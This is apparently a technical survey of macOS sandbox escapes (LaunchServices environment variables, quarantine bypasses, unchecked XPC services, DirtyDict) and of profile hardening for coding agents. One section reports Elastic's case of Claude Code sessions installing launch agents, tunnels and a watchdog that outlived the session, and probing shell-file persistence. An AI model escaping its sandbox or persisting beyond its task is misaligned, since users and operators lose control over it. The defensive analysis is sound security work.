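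Wardle's suggestions are easier to apply independently. Office applications rarely have a legitimate reason to start download tools or script interpreters, so a monitor can treat those child processes as suspicious. It should also report new launch agents and login items. Wardle's monitoring tool, BlockBlock, detected the login item in this attack without prior information about the attack. Jamf's *Office Drama on MacOS* likewise concludes that several parts of the attack are easy to detect.

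A monitor that watches Word's child processes may catch the preparations for an escape. The escaped program is not a child of Word, so to follow it the monitor also has to record requests to LaunchServices and changes to the files that control logins.

### Launch agents in a coding-agent session, July 2026

Coding agents make this kind of monitoring harder because installing a background program can be part of a legitimate task. In a report by Mika Ayenson, the security company Elastic examined one such case using records from its monitoring software on a developer's Mac.

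On 23 July 2026, shells running under Claude Code logged in to a web application through a temporary public address and retrieved figures, including spending. The session opened a tunnel, which makes a service on a private computer reachable from the internet, and wrote and loaded launch agents. Their names referred to a server, several tunnels and a watchdog. The watchdog ran every 60 seconds and apparently checked that the public address still worked.

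A launch agent can outlive the agent session that created it. Elastic first saw the tunnelling program ngrok running under a shell, and later under launchd as well. This is consistent with a launch agent having taken over running ngrok, though Elastic doesn't trace the launchd start from beginning to end.

The evidence for the full sequence comes from a single machine. Elastic also describes three shorter cases on other machines, but reports no installed launch agents in them. In one, Claude Code tested whether it could use a shell settings file for persistence, which means continuing to run after a restart. Microsoft's team had used the same kind of file against Terminal.

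Elastic doesn't report that Claude Code was sandboxed. The sessions had flags for bypassing permission prompts, but those prompts ask for a person's approval and are separate from the operating-system sandbox. The case is therefore not evidence of a sandbox escape, because an unsandboxed shell can write a launch agent with the user's ordinary rights.

The records also don't show why it happened. Elastic thinks the developer may have been using the agent to run a private dashboard remotely, but that the same events could be part of something more serious. It does not call the activity confirmed malware. The monitoring software did not capture every command in full, so Elastic had to reconstruct the typical form of one tunnel command. Data from one machine can't show how often coding agents install launch agents, or whether they usually do so at a user's request.

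Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers*, which covers a week of records from June 2026, describes a comparable event on Windows. The coding tool Cursor tried to put a script in the startup folder, whose contents run at login, and Sophos' software blocked it. The file's name suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos had no copy of the script and could not confirm its purpose.

Elastic advises security teams to keep treating new launch agents as serious even when a trusted coding agent created them. A sandbox could prevent some of these installations. If a profile limits writing to the project folder, the kernel blocks commands from putting a file in LaunchAgents, and a rule against job creation stops them from loading a job into launchd directly. Neither rule helps if a command can get an unconfined program to write the file, as Wardle did with Archive Utility.

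## Flaws in how LaunchServices vetted requests from sandboxed applications

In 2021 Apple fixed three flaws that let a sandboxed application run its own code outside the sandbox through an ordinary request to open something. Ron Waisberg, a security engineer at the identity company Okta, found two of them and shares credit for the third. At Black Hat Europe that November, he explained how macOS routes these requests and why Apple's first fix was not enough.

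### The route from a sandboxed application to launchd

Waisberg found two rules in application.sb, the file that contains Apple's App Sandbox profile, that let a sandboxed application start a program through LaunchServices. One allows `lsopen`, and the other allows `mach-lookup` for the service `com.apple.coreservices.quarantine-resolver`.

CoreServicesUIAgent, the program behind the service, handles launch requests from sandboxed applications and passes them on towards launchd. It also displays macOS's warnings about downloaded files. The name suggests only this second role, so someone reviewing a profile could easily miss that the service helps a process start applications.

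| Step | Who is asking | On whose authority | What macOS checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The application calls LaunchServices | The sandboxed application | Its own, as limited by its profile | Whether the profile allows lsopen |
| 2. LaunchServices sends an XPC message to CoreServicesUIAgent | Still the application, because this LaunchServices code runs inside its process | Its own | Whether the profile allows lookup of the service |
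| 3. CoreServicesUIAgent sends a launch request to runningboardd, which manages running applications | CoreServicesUIAgent | CoreServicesUIAgent's | What a sandboxed caller may put in the request |
| 4. runningboardd submits a job to launchd | runningboardd | runningboardd's | At most, whether runningboardd may create jobs |
| 5. launchd starts the application | launchd | launchd's | The new program's own profile, if it has one |

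The application's profile has no effect after step 2. CoreServicesUIAgent is the last program in the chain that deals with the application directly, so it is the last one well placed to decide which parts of the request to accept. A request can include the documents or addresses to open, the application to open them with, and a set of environment variables for the new process.

According to Waisberg, Apple intended this route for helper applications, and its App Sandbox guide requires a helper to have its own sandbox. But the same route also opens other applications, including unsandboxed ones, which makes the missing inheritance much more serious.

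### Environment variables from a sandboxed caller

Waisberg's first finding was that a sandboxed application could set the environment variables of an application that macOS then started outside the sandbox. It could do this without a specially built message, because Apple's normal programming interface for opening applications has a setting for them.

Some environment variables only affect preferences such as language, but one kind makes a program load an extra code library as it starts, which developers use for debugging. macOS ignores these variables when it starts most of Apple's own programs, but Waisberg found an application supplied with macOS that still loaded the library. The sandboxed application could supply the library itself, so its code ran outside the sandbox with the user's ordinary rights.

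Apple's *About the security content of macOS Big Sur 11.4* (2021) lists the flaw under LaunchServices as CVE-2021-30677, credits Waisberg, and describes the fix as "improved environment sanitization". Apple released that update on 24 May 2021. The *CVE-2021-30677* entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, also records fixes for two older macOS versions, Catalina and Mojave, and for iPhones, iPads, Apple TVs and Apple Watches.

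Waisberg examined the repaired code. When a sandboxed client made a request, the service now discarded variables whose names began with the library loader's prefix or the memory allocator's, but it let other variables through.

#### A check that ran inside the sandboxed process

Big Sur had also started copying the requesting application's environment variables into programs opened at its request. Apple's engineers had seen a danger in this, since many programs load settings or plug-ins from the home folder. If the requester was sandboxed, LaunchServices therefore left out the variables that give the locations of the home and temporary folders.

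But the code that left them out ran at step 1, inside the sandboxed application. A hostile application could skip it by sending its own message to CoreServicesUIAgent, which did not repeat the check. Relying on a check in the client is a common mistake in programs that exchange messages. Although such a check can catch accidental errors, it doesn't stop an attack because whoever controls the client can remove it.

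Waisberg found two ways to use this. The first, which Perception Point also published, was the Terminal method with a substituted home folder. The second used Apple's XPC library, which strips a certain prefix from the names of variables that have it and passes them to any XPC service the new application starts. A filter that checked for the original name at launch would therefore miss the prefixed variable, which took effect only in the service. Waisberg demonstrated this with Apple's Music application, whose visual effects service loaded a plug-in from the wrong folder.

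Apple fixed both as CVE-2021-30864. Wiz's *CVE-2021-30864* credits Waisberg and Perception Point's Ron Hass with the discovery and lists Big Sur 11.6 and Monterey 12.0.1 as the fixed versions. This time Apple put the check in the receiving service, which replaced the caller's home folder with its own and dropped the prefixed variables.

#### Two fields for the same choice

LaunchServices is supposed to refuse bare command-line programs, but Waisberg found that it applied this restriction to only one of the two places in a request that could name a program. A deprecated programming interface still used the other, so a sandboxed application could have macOS start a script interpreter outside the sandbox with environment variables that the interpreter treated as code.

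Apple (2021) fixed this in Big Sur 11.5 as CVE-2021-30783, with "improved access restrictions". When a sandboxed caller makes the request, the repaired service won't launch a program that isn't part of an application bundle, the standard folder structure of a Mac application. Deprecating an interface doesn't remove it from the attack surface, because the service must still handle the old form of request for as long as existing applications use it.

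#### Variables that Apple doesn't know about

Waisberg called Apple's approach "whac-a-mole". After all three fixes, sandboxed applications could still launch unsandboxed ones and set most of their environment variables. Apple had blocked the variables it knew to be dangerous in its own software, but third-party programs have variables of their own.

The clearest example is Electron, a framework for building desktop applications with web technology. Each Electron application contains a complete JavaScript runtime, and certain environment variables make the application run a script of the caller's choice. The flaw in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code received its own identifier, CVE-2021-42322. Electron's maintainers told Waisberg that "physically local" attacks were outside their threat model, but said they would keep filtering one of the dangerous options as a security measure.

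Developers can turn the feature off. In 2021 Waisberg listed Slack, Teams, Spotify and Visual Studio Code as protected, and Signal, WhatsApp, Docker and Discord as unprotected, though some of those will have changed since. In wts.dev's *DirtyDict*, which covers flaws that Apple numbered in 2025, the security researcher Noah Gregory described injecting a keylogger into Discord and thought many Electron applications were probably still open to code injection.

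An environment variable can even affect the sandbox of the program that receives it. *Sandboxing on macOS* explains that a profile can take parameters, which a program supplies when it applies the profile. Waisberg pointed to an Apple helper program that sets its profile's home-folder parameter by calling a function that environment variables can influence. A rule that appears to restrict the helper to the user's home folder could then refer to a different folder.

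LaunchServices would probably have been safer if it had discarded every environment variable from a sandboxed caller except a short list of harmless ones. Apple can't know how every application on a Mac interprets its environment, so a list of forbidden variables will always be incomplete. With the short list, some legitimate launches would lose settings they relied on, which Apple may have judged too disruptive for a security update.

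Defenders can see some of these attempts. After the first fix, macOS logged a message whenever it ignored a variable "in launch from sandboxed client". Waisberg also recommended recording the environment of each new process and comparing the sandbox status of the requester with that of the program it launched. That comparison needs a tool that can identify the real requester.

### CVE-2022-26696 and Terminal's installer mode

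Wojciech Reguła of the security company SecuRing found a flaw that involved both LaunchServices' handling of variables and a decision inside Terminal. Zero Day Initiative's *Apple macOS LaunchServices Sandbox Escape Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2022) attributes the flaw to how LaunchServices handled XPC messages. A crafted message could trigger a privileged operation and run code with the current user's rights. An attacker had to be running code on the Mac already, and gained the user's access to files but not control of the whole machine.

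Terminal had a defence against inherited variables. In *macOS*, a 2025 analysis of sandbox escapes, clalxk decompiled Terminal and found that it normally discarded the caller's values for the home folder, the shell and the list of folders to search for commands. It kept them when running in the macOS installer or recovery system, a minimal environment where they may be needed. Terminal detected that environment by checking whether another variable was set, and a sandboxed caller could set that variable too.

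The caller could therefore turn off the defence and then supply the values it would have removed. According to SecurityWeek, Reguła traced the root cause further back, to macOS letting sandboxed applications launch programs outside their own profile and set those programs' variables.

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports researchers' findings to vendors, told Apple about the flaw on 22 December 2021. Apple fixed it in macOS Monterey 12.4 on 16 May 2022, and the public advisory followed on 15 August. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Monterey 12.4* (2022) didn't list the flaw until September. The entry appears under Terminal, not LaunchServices, and also credits Waisberg, Hass and an anonymous researcher, so at least four people had evidently been looking at the same weakness.

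According to clalxk, Apple stopped Terminal from relying on the installer variable and made LaunchServices detect whether the process sending it an XPC message is sandboxed. This detection can't have been entirely new, because LaunchServices already distinguished sandboxed clients in Waisberg's log message from 2021. More likely, Apple started using the information in more of its decisions. clalxk says this general tightening stopped the published LaunchServices escapes from working, including the standard-input flaw CVE-2022-26706.

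The same update fixed another escape, CVE-2022-26755, which Arsenii Kostromin found in Tcl, a scripting language supplied with macOS. Apple described that fix, too, as improved environment sanitization. Apple's component labels seem to identify the code it changed, so searching its notes only for "LaunchServices" will miss some of the escapes that involve launching a program, such as Waisberg's second CVE of 2021, which is listed under CoreServices.

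### How the quarantine attribute is meant to help

All of these attacks misused a program already on the Mac. A simpler attack would be for a sandboxed application to write a new, unsandboxed application into a folder it controls and ask LaunchServices to open it. The attacker would not need an environment variable, because the new program could contain any code they wanted.

The quarantine attribute is supposed to prevent this. macOS adds it to files created by an application in the App Sandbox. Microsoft's team encountered it when Terminal and Python would not run scripts that Word had written. If the sandboxed application asks LaunchServices to open a program with this attribute, macOS can identify the program as coming from an untrusted source and block it. This partly compensates for the launched program not inheriting a sandbox profile.

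This protection depends on the quarantine mark staying with the file. Some file systems may not store it, and a program that copies or unpacks the file may not carry it over. If macOS treats an unmarked file as safe, any way of losing the mark becomes a possible sandbox escape. Slides from a 2024 Black Hat talk on macOS include a section on turning "a traditionally useless bug" into an escape that depends on a missing quarantine mark. On its own, failing to mark a file seems like a minor fault. The speaker reported more than 40 exploitable logic flaws since July 2023 and had to adjust the slides because Apple hadn't yet patched some of them.

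#### CVE-2023-32364

Gergely Kalman found a case in which the launch check relied on a quarantine attribute that could be absent. Wiz's *CVE-2023-32364* describes a combination of three problems, the first of which is that macOS lets users without administrative rights mount file systems (attach a disk or similar source of files at a folder). A sandboxed process could end up with a program that lacked the attribute, and the launch check then did not block it. This allowed an escape from the sandbox, and the flaw has a severity score of 8.6 out of 10.

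Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-4267 · Apple · Apple Macos* (2023) dates the disclosure to 24 July 2023. Apple fixed the flaw in macOS Ventura 13.5, and Rapid7's *OS X update for AppSandbox (CVE-2023-32364)* (2023) also points users of older systems to versions 12.6.8 and 11.7.9. Apple listed the flaw under AppSandbox and said only that it had addressed "a logic issue" with "improved restrictions", without specifying whether it restricted the mounting, the launching or both.

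#### Later quarantine fixes

A related flaw, CVE-2023-42838, involved disk images, files that macOS can mount as disks. Csaba Fitzl's 2024 slides for the MacSysAdmin conference trace it to diskarbitrationd, the system service that mounts disks. When a disk image was quarantined, diskarbitrationd should have quarantined the mounted disk too, but it didn't. The system's record of devices contained the quarantine information, but the service never looked it up.

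According to Fitzl, Apple moved the decision into the kernel, which now quarantines every mount whose underlying device is quarantined, instead of adding the missing lookup to diskarbitrationd. This is a better repair because it no longer relies on each program that mounts a disk to pass on the quarantine mark.

Apple fixed two more sandbox escapes in 2025, describing each as "a file quarantine bypass" that it had addressed with "additional checks". It fixed the first in Sequoia 15.4, Sonoma 14.7.5 and Ventura 13.7.5, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-31189*. It fixed the second in Sequoia 15.5, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-31244* (2025) gives its publication date as 12 May. Apple said either flaw might let an application break out of its sandbox, so the sandbox still depended on the quarantine attribute.

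Recent versions of macOS also attach a provenance attribute to some files, which links a file to the application that wrote it. It would be unwise to rely on this attribute to prevent sandbox escapes, because Apple has published little about how it works and mentions only quarantine in its descriptions of the 2025 fixes. In principle, though, it could help macOS refuse a program that a sandboxed process has just created.

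#### Custom profiles

The evidence that macOS marks a sandboxed process's files as quarantined comes from the App Sandbox. There is no comparable evidence for processes under custom sandbox-exec profiles. macOS doesn't set up those profiles automatically, which is some reason to doubt that it marks those processes' files too. *Sandboxing on macOS* describes both kinds of sandboxing in detail but doesn't mention quarantine.

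The difference matters for coding agents, which use custom profiles to confine compilers and other tools that create programs. Compilers run from an ordinary terminal produce files without the quarantine attribute, so that developers can test what they build. If the same is true under a custom profile, and the profile permits lsopen, as some agents' profiles do, a confined command could build an application inside the project folder and have LaunchServices open it unconfined. Until someone shows that macOS adds the attribute to files created under a custom profile, it is safer for people who write these profiles to assume that it doesn't.

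### What a stricter profile would have blocked

macOS wrongly accepted information from the caller in the first two flaws in the table, and a missing mark in the third.

| Flaw | What macOS accepted | Would denying lsopen and the service lookup have blocked it? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-30677 | Environment variables that a sandboxed caller chose for an unsandboxed program | Yes |
| CVE-2022-26696 | A caller's variable as evidence that Terminal was running in the installer | Yes |
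| CVE-2023-32364 | The absence of a quarantine attribute as evidence that a program was safe to open | Yes for the launch, though an unmarked program might remain on disk |

A profile should deny both lsopen and the lookup. Waisberg bypassed one of Apple's checks by skipping the LaunchServices code and messaging CoreServicesUIAgent directly. The same method would defeat a rule against lsopen if macOS checked lsopen only in that code, and Waisberg's slides don't establish which program enforces it. If the profile also denies the lookup, the process can't send the message. Apple may have added or renamed services since Waisberg mapped this chain on Big Sur, which is another reason to start from a deny-default profile.

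The third flaw shows a limit of denying launches, since an unmarked program that a sandboxed process leaves behind can still run later if the user or another program opens it. Denying the launch stops the process from running the program immediately, which removes most of the danger during an unattended coding session but not all of it afterwards.

DirtyDict, Gregory's name for a series of flaws in macOS's spell-checking services, relied on another part of the App Sandbox profile, which lets an application contact any service whose name has the ending that macOS gives to spell checkers. A client could name a dictionary, and the service failed to check that the name referred to a file in its dictionary folder. A sandboxed application could therefore make the service read the user's other text files or add lines to them.

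Gregory turned this into a full escape by adding commands to a shell settings file and opening Terminal. The caller could hide the launch by asking for Terminal to start without a window or an icon. The quarantine check had no newly written program to stop, because Terminal is one of Apple's own applications. Apple first fixed its two spell-checking programs separately, as CVE-2025-43266 and CVE-2025-43190. After Gregory pointed out that other companies' spell checkers were still vulnerable, Apple put the check into the underlying programming interface, as CVE-2025-43518.

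A profile that denied lsopen and the LaunchServices lookup would have stopped Gregory's immediate launch of Terminal. But the spell-checking service could still have read and changed the user's files, and the added commands would have run the next time the user opened a terminal window. Blocking the whole attack would also have required denying the spell-checking lookup. Few people writing a profile for command-line tools would think of spell checking as a risk, though most of those tools don't need it.

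## System services that did not check who was calling

Several Apple services did not distinguish sandboxed callers from others, so a sandboxed application could connect to them and have them move, unpack or read files that its own profile barred it from accessing. LaunchServices did make this distinction, although it sometimes accepted too much of what sandboxed callers sent.

### An App Store helper that ran as root

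StorePrivilegedTaskService moves files for the Mac App Store, adds purchase receipts to applications and removes the quarantine attribute from downloads. Ordinary users lack permission for some of these tasks, so the service runs as root, the account with full administrative rights. Computest Sector 7's *Sandbox escape + privilege escalation in StorePrivilegedTaskService* (2021) explains how a sandboxed application could use the service's root privileges.

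The helper is an XPC service, a small program that a developer packages inside an application or a framework (a bundle of shared code that many programs can load). launchd starts an XPC service when a client connects, and the service quits when no client needs it. The service's type determines whether each application gets its own copy, all of one user's applications share a copy, or the whole machine shares a single copy that runs as root. StorePrivilegedTaskService was of the root type, which only Apple can use.

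Other programs can load a framework that Apple made for its own software and then connect to the XPC services inside it. The App Sandbox didn't prevent this. The service looked private because it was inside such a framework, but it accepted every connection without checking which program had made it, so the application could call its functions.

Computest had often seen the same omission in other companies' software. Many applications install a helper that runs as root so that users without administrative rights can install updates, and many of these helpers don't check that requests come from their own application. Computest traces the habit partly to Xcode, Apple's development tool, whose template for a new XPC service contains no caller check. For most developers this is harmless, because an unsandboxed program gains almost nothing by connecting to another application's XPC service. Computest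 thinks this gives developers a false sense of security, which leads them to leave the check out of services that run as root.

The argument that the template is harmless also depends on the caller being unsandboxed. Almost any helper outside the App Sandbox can do something that a program inside it can't.

Apple had given StorePrivilegedTaskService two more safeguards, and both failed. The service's sandbox profile was supposed to limit it to certain files in applications that the App Store was downloading. The profile matched paths by pattern, but the patterns didn't fix where a path had to end, so they also covered folders that a hostile application could create. For some operations, the service also checked that a path began in a permitted folder. The check didn't account for references to parent folders, so the path could still lead somewhere else. This is called path traversal.

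The simplest result was an escape from the sandbox. The service could change the quarantine attribute on a program the application had written, and macOS would then open the program without a warning. Computest also gained root by using the service to replace Apple's Malware Removal Tool, which macOS ran as root at every startup. The service could replace the tool because Apple kept it off the sealed system volume to allow quick updates.

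The service's profile would not have let it delete the tool, but did let it move the tool. Deleting a folder requires permission for every file inside, while moving one requires permission only for the folder and its destination. A profile that protects a folder's contents may therefore still let a process replace the whole folder.

Computest reported the flaw, CVE-2021-30688, on 19 January 2021. Apple fixed it on 24 May in macOS 11.4, which also contained its first fix for Waisberg's environment-variable flaws. The service now checks the caller's entitlements before accepting a connection. Apple also tightened the service's profile and corrected the path checks. The entitlement check alone would have stopped Computest's attack, but Computest points out that the other two changes would probably prevent a future mistake in that check from being exploitable. Few of Apple's other fixes to services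 in these years were as thorough.

### Jin's survey of framework services

StorePrivilegedTaskService was one of many XPC services inside Apple's frameworks. Mickey Jin, an independent researcher whom Apple has credited with finding more than 300 vulnerabilities, examined a whole class of them. Jin presented the results at the Power of Community conference in Seoul in November 2024, as Security.NL's *Onderzoeker weet Apples macOS-sandbox keer op keer te omzeilen* (2024) reported. Jin titled the work "A New Era of macOS Sandbox Escapes" and claimed more than ten new vulnerabilities in the subtitle.

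#### Why a list of service names missed them

launchd sorts services into domains, which determine who can find them. One domain covers the whole machine, others cover individual users, and a process can also have a small domain of its own. Tencent Xuanwu Lab (2021) described these process domains while explaining a different flaw, CVE-2020-9971. Apple's XPC library creates the domain and adds services to it automatically as a program starts, so a developer may never know it exists. Tencent's example was the program that plays system sounds. Its domain contained ten services, and none of them was running.

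Jin looked at the type of XPC service that runs as a separate copy for each application. HackTricks explains that an application's domain contained the services that it and its frameworks required. The application could add more with very little code by loading another framework.

A profile's list of permitted services didn't show this exposure, because the services in Jin's survey were available through the process's own domain. By contrast, someone reviewing the App Sandbox profile would find CoreServicesUIAgent, which has a rule that names it exactly. Which of the surveyed services an application could reach depended on the frameworks it loaded and on what Apple had included in that version of macOS.

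Apple had not expected sandboxed applications to call these services, according to Decrypt LOL's *Analysis of macOS Sandbox Vulnerabilities and Security Concerns* (2024), a summary of Jin's work. This would explain why some lacked entitlement checks. The type is also misleading. launchd starts each copy of a service, so the copy doesn't inherit the application's sandbox profile, even though it serves only that application.

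#### What Jin found

Anyone with a Mac can list all the candidate services, because each is a separate bundle in one of the system's framework folders and its configuration declares its type. It was presumably harder to work out what each service would do for a caller and whether it checked the caller first. Apple could have made the same survey more easily, because it has the source code.

Decrypt LOL lists seven of the resulting CVEs and indicates there were others. Some of the services ran a caller's commands without sandbox restrictions. Others unpacked archives or gave access to files that the caller couldn't reach.

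A sandboxed process can escape through a service that only writes files, because those files may lack the quarantine mark that the App Sandbox adds. Most of Apple's background services run under custom profiles, an arrangement Decrypt LOL calls the Service Sandbox, and macOS doesn't quarantine the files these services write unless the services use specific APIs. This account is second-hand, but it adds to the doubt about whether macOS quarantines programs that a coding agent's commands build under a custom profile.

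#### One fix per service

Apple removed some of the services and added entitlement checks to others. In March 2023, it fixed CVE-2023-27944 with "a new entitlement" in macOS 13.3, 12.6.4 and 11.7.5, according to Rapid7's *OS X update for XPC (CVE-2023-27944)* (2023). Positive Technologies' *PT-2023-23780 · Apple · Apple Macos* (2023) lists another flaw, CVE-2023-32414, which Apple fixed that May in macOS 13.4 with "improved checks". That entry classifies the flaw as inadequate encryption strength, which has no obvious connection to a sandbox escape. A reader who saw these entries separately would be unlikely to notice that the flaws belonged to the same class.

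Removing a service is a more dependable fix than adding an entitlement check, because nobody can later introduce a mistake into deleted code. The check protects only the service that contains it. Jin gave the talk twenty months after the March 2023 fix, and Security.NL reported that in the month of the talk Apple had released updates for several more of Jin's findings.

A general fix would make services of this type refuse sandboxed callers unless their developers opted in. HackTricks uses the past tense to describe how visible these services were, so Apple may have restricted their visibility since, but the published notes on the individual flaws don't mention such a change.

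### DirtyDict and the rule for spell checkers

Every application with a text field has a good reason to use spell checking. Other companies can write spell checkers for macOS, and Apple can't know their service names in advance. When a spell checker registers, macOS builds a service name from its language and vendor and adds the ending `_OpenStep`. The App Sandbox rule quoted by wts.dev permits mach-lookup for any global name with that ending.

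When a profile lists a service by its exact name, the profile's author can examine that service before allowing it. A pattern allows every service whose name matches, including those that Apple or another company adds years later. New services can therefore become reachable without anyone editing a rule, which gives up part of the benefit of a deny-default profile. Because the pattern checks only the name, a match doesn't show that the service is a spell checker or that its developer wrote it with hostile callers in mind.

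Macs included two programs that fit the pattern, AppleSpell and OpenSpell. AppleSpell did most of the spell checking. OpenSpell was normally not running, but a caller could start it, so checking the running processes would not have revealed the exposure.

#### What the services failed to check

The spell checkers communicated through Distributed Objects, a messaging system that lets one program call functions in another almost as if they were its own. Apple has since replaced it with XPC. Gregory found that clients could also call undocumented functions. Two of these turned a dictionary name into a file path without checking the name for references to parent folders.

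To prevent this, the service needed to check the request, as it has done since the final repair. Checking the caller would not have helped, because the service is supposed to serve every application. Services that must work on a client's own files can also accept a file that the client has already opened, instead of a path. That way, the kernel checks the client's sandbox profile when the client opens the file.

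The attack worked only on text files that belonged to the logged-in user, and it could add lines but not change existing ones. The service also sorted the lines, so a document would come back scrambled. But sorting does little to protect a file of passwords and access keys, because developers usually put each one on its own line. Gregory expected many monitoring tools to miss the access because the process that opened the file was part of macOS, but had not tested how closely such tools watch system processes.

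#### Five CVEs for one weakness

Jin found the weakness before Gregory, but Gregory was the first to describe it publicly. Each of Apple's early fixes protected one way of reaching the faulty code.

| Flaw | Reported by | Where the path check was missing |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-32444 | Jin | AppleSpell's newer XPC interface |
| CVE-2024-27887 | Jin | Unpublished; Jin described the flaw as a way around the previous fix |
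| CVE-2025-43266 | Gregory | AppleSpell's older Distributed Objects interface |
| CVE-2025-43190 | Gregory | OpenSpell |
| CVE-2025-43518 | Gregory | The programming interface underneath all spell checkers, including other companies' |

Apple released the first fix in July 2023, in macOS 13.5, 12.6.8 and 11.7.9 (Rapid7, 2023), and the last in December 2025, in the group of updates that included iOS 26.2. For almost two and a half years, Apple repaired individual programs while the code they shared stayed vulnerable. A sixth flaw, CVE-2025-43469, may belong to the series, but Gregory knew only that Apple had listed it under spell checking.

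Gregory's article is undated. Gregory withheld it until Apple had fixed the shared code, so it was published no earlier than December 2025. *Escaping the Apple Sandbox by Spawning an Executable*, Gregory's 2026 article on wts.dev, refers back to it.

The severity scores are a poor guide to this series. Wiz rates CVE-2025-43518 as low severity, at 3.3 out of 10, while Rapid7 gives 7.5 to the first flaw, which led to the same faulty code. The low score is for the flaw as a way to read files, but Gregory had combined the same weakness with a launch of Terminal to escape the sandbox completely. Scoring a flaw in isolation leaves out what else a sandbox profile permits.

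### How a service can identify its caller

A service has to get a client's identity from the kernel, because it can't rely on what the client states about itself. Synacktiv's *macOS XPC Exploitation* examines a service that identified a client from a port the client had supplied, and criticises this as very bad design.

#### Process numbers and audit tokens

Many services have used the process ID, a number the kernel assigns to each process, to look up the caller and check its permissions. This is unsafe because the same ID can later refer to a different program. Computest explains that a client can send its request and then switch its process to another program, which keeps the ID. A service that checks after the switch examines the wrong program and may approve the request.

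An audit token solves this problem. It is a small record of the sender's identity that the kernel supplies with each Mach message, and the sender can't forge it. It includes the process number and a version number that increases when the process switches programs, so a service can tell if the process has switched since sending the message. In *macOS vulnerabilities hiding in plain sight*, Fitzl (2022) also advised developers to use the token for XPC and Mach connections.

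Apple made the unsafe method easier to use. According to HackTricks' *macOS XPC Connecting Process Check*, the programming interface most developers use for XPC makes the process number public but keeps the audit token private. Developers who followed Apple's documentation therefore found the process number. Since macOS 13, a public alternative has let a service specify what signature its clients must have, and the XPC library enforces it. But when the security company Quarkslab examined Intego's Mac security software in 2026, it found that checks based on process numbers were still failing in privileged services.

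#### From a process to a permission

An audit token identifies a process but doesn't establish that the process should have access. To decide that, the service can check the program's code signature. The example in HackTricks' guide requires a certificate issued by Apple, a particular program identifier, a particular developer and a minimum version. Without the version requirement, an attacker could make requests through an old copy of the genuine client by exploiting flaws that its developer has since fixed.

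Even an up-to-date client is a problem if someone can load other code into it, as Waisberg did with environment variables. The Eclectic Light Company's *XPC* (2026) therefore advises services to check that the client uses the hardened runtime, which protects a running program against tampering, and has no entitlement that weakens that protection. Fitzl added that the service must check the code in memory rather than the file on disk, because macOS lets people change an application's file while it is running. Two TCC bypasses had worked because macOS checked the file.

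Apple usually relies on entitlements for its own services, as in the fixes for StorePrivilegedTaskService and CVE-2023-27944. This works well for Apple because it controls which programs can carry its private entitlements. It closed a gap in sandbox inheritance the same way. As wts.dev explains, a sandboxed process could once choose one of Apple's built-in sandbox profiles for a program it started, and that program could then change files its parent could not. Apple now allows only processes with a private entitlement to make this choice.

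#### Where the check belongs

The service, not the client, must check who is calling, as Waisberg's bypass of the LaunchServices filter showed. It should do this before it does any work for the client. HackTricks' example puts the check in the function that accepts or refuses a new connection, so a refused client cannot call anything else. Some of Apple's services go further and declare their permitted clients in a configuration file, as Jin's *CVE-2023-42942* describes. Such a declaration is easier to audit than a check in the code.

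A service can reasonably check each request separately when some of its functions are more sensitive than others, but it must then use the token from the message it is handling. The login-item daemon smd failed to use that token.

Even a service that checks its callers correctly can be attacked by a client that is allowed to connect and then exploits a memory error, such as the one Franke (2025) found in the audio daemon coreaudiod. The check also doesn't show who is directing the calling program. If a coding agent's sandbox profile lets commands run Apple's own tools, a hostile script can start one that has the right signature and entitlements, and a service would probably accept its request. But the tool inherits the script's sandbox profile, so a rule that denies looking up the service still applies to it.

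### Which services an exact list would have blocked

None of the researchers tested these flaws under a deny-default profile that allows only a short list of services by exact name, so whether the flaws would work under one has to be inferred from how each connection worked.

DirtyDict would almost certainly not have worked, because it depended on a pattern, and a profile without that pattern denies lookups of spell checkers. If the profile's author had listed AppleSpell by name because some tool needed it, the profile would have exposed that service but not OpenSpell or other companies' spell checkers.

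StorePrivilegedTaskService and the services in Jin's survey might still have been reachable. Seatbelt's profile language has separate filters for global names and XPC service names, so a list of global names may not cover services bundled with a framework. A profile that denies by default should block both kinds, but the App Sandbox profile also lists services by name, and sandboxed applications still reached these. The safest course for a profile's author is to deny XPC service names explicitly, then test from inside the sandbox that a connection to a framework's service fails.

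If the connection had succeeded, little else in a typical agent's profile would have prevented the attack on StorePrivilegedTaskService. Loading a framework requires only read access to system files, which most programs need to start. Denying lsopen and the LaunchServices lookup would have stopped a command from immediately opening a program whose quarantine attribute the service had changed, but it would not have blocked Computest's route to root, which needed only a restart.

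## How Firefox, Chromium and WebKit reduced access to system services

Browsers run code from every website their users visit, so their developers have worked for years towards sandbox profiles that permit only a short list of services. Their public bug trackers record the problems they ran into.

Modern browsers divide their work among several processes. A main process with the user's ordinary rights starts helpers that display pages, draw graphics or decode video, and each kind of helper has its own sandbox profile. An attacker who takes over the helper that displays pages usually needs a second flaw to escape its sandbox, and can look for one in any Mach service the helper can reach.

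Deleting a service from a profile is a one-line change, but it doesn't affect a connection that the process already has. Seatbelt applies the mach-lookup rule when a process asks launchd for a service. A process that obtained the service before entering its sandbox keeps the right to send messages to it.

### Chromium applies the profile before loading Apple's frameworks

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome, once relied on connections opened before the sandbox took effect. Its helper processes began with an unsandboxed "warm-up", in which they called Apple's frameworks so that these could open the files and services they needed, and then entered the sandbox. In *Mac Sandbox V2 Design Doc*, kerrnel and rsesek explain that Chromium's developers had not known how to find out what the frameworks used. A process could therefore have a profile that looked strict and still hold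 connections that nobody had listed and that changed with each macOS release.

The second version of the sandbox reverses the order.

1. The main process starts a small helper program and sends it a profile through a pipe, a channel between two processes.
2. The helper applies the profile to itself.
3. The helper then loads the library that contains most of Chromium's code, and this library loads Apple's frameworks.

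The helper has to be small because some frameworks contain initialisers, code that runs as soon as a framework loads. Some initialisers open Mach ports and keep them. If the helper linked directly to those frameworks, the initialisers would run before the helper's own code could apply a sandbox profile. It therefore links only to the basic system library and the sandboxing code.

The profile denies everything by default. Chromium's developers list each file, service and system setting that a helper may use, after analysing whether access is safe. Relying on a list makes a macOS update more likely to break something, because a framework may start using a service that isn't on it. kerrnel and rsesek accepted this "compatibility risk" in return for less security risk. The new design eliminates the unsandboxed phase, but an attacker can still use any service on the list, so their document overstates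 the benefit when it describes the design as eliminating security risk. By January 2025 Chromium used the design for every type of process except the one that handles graphics.

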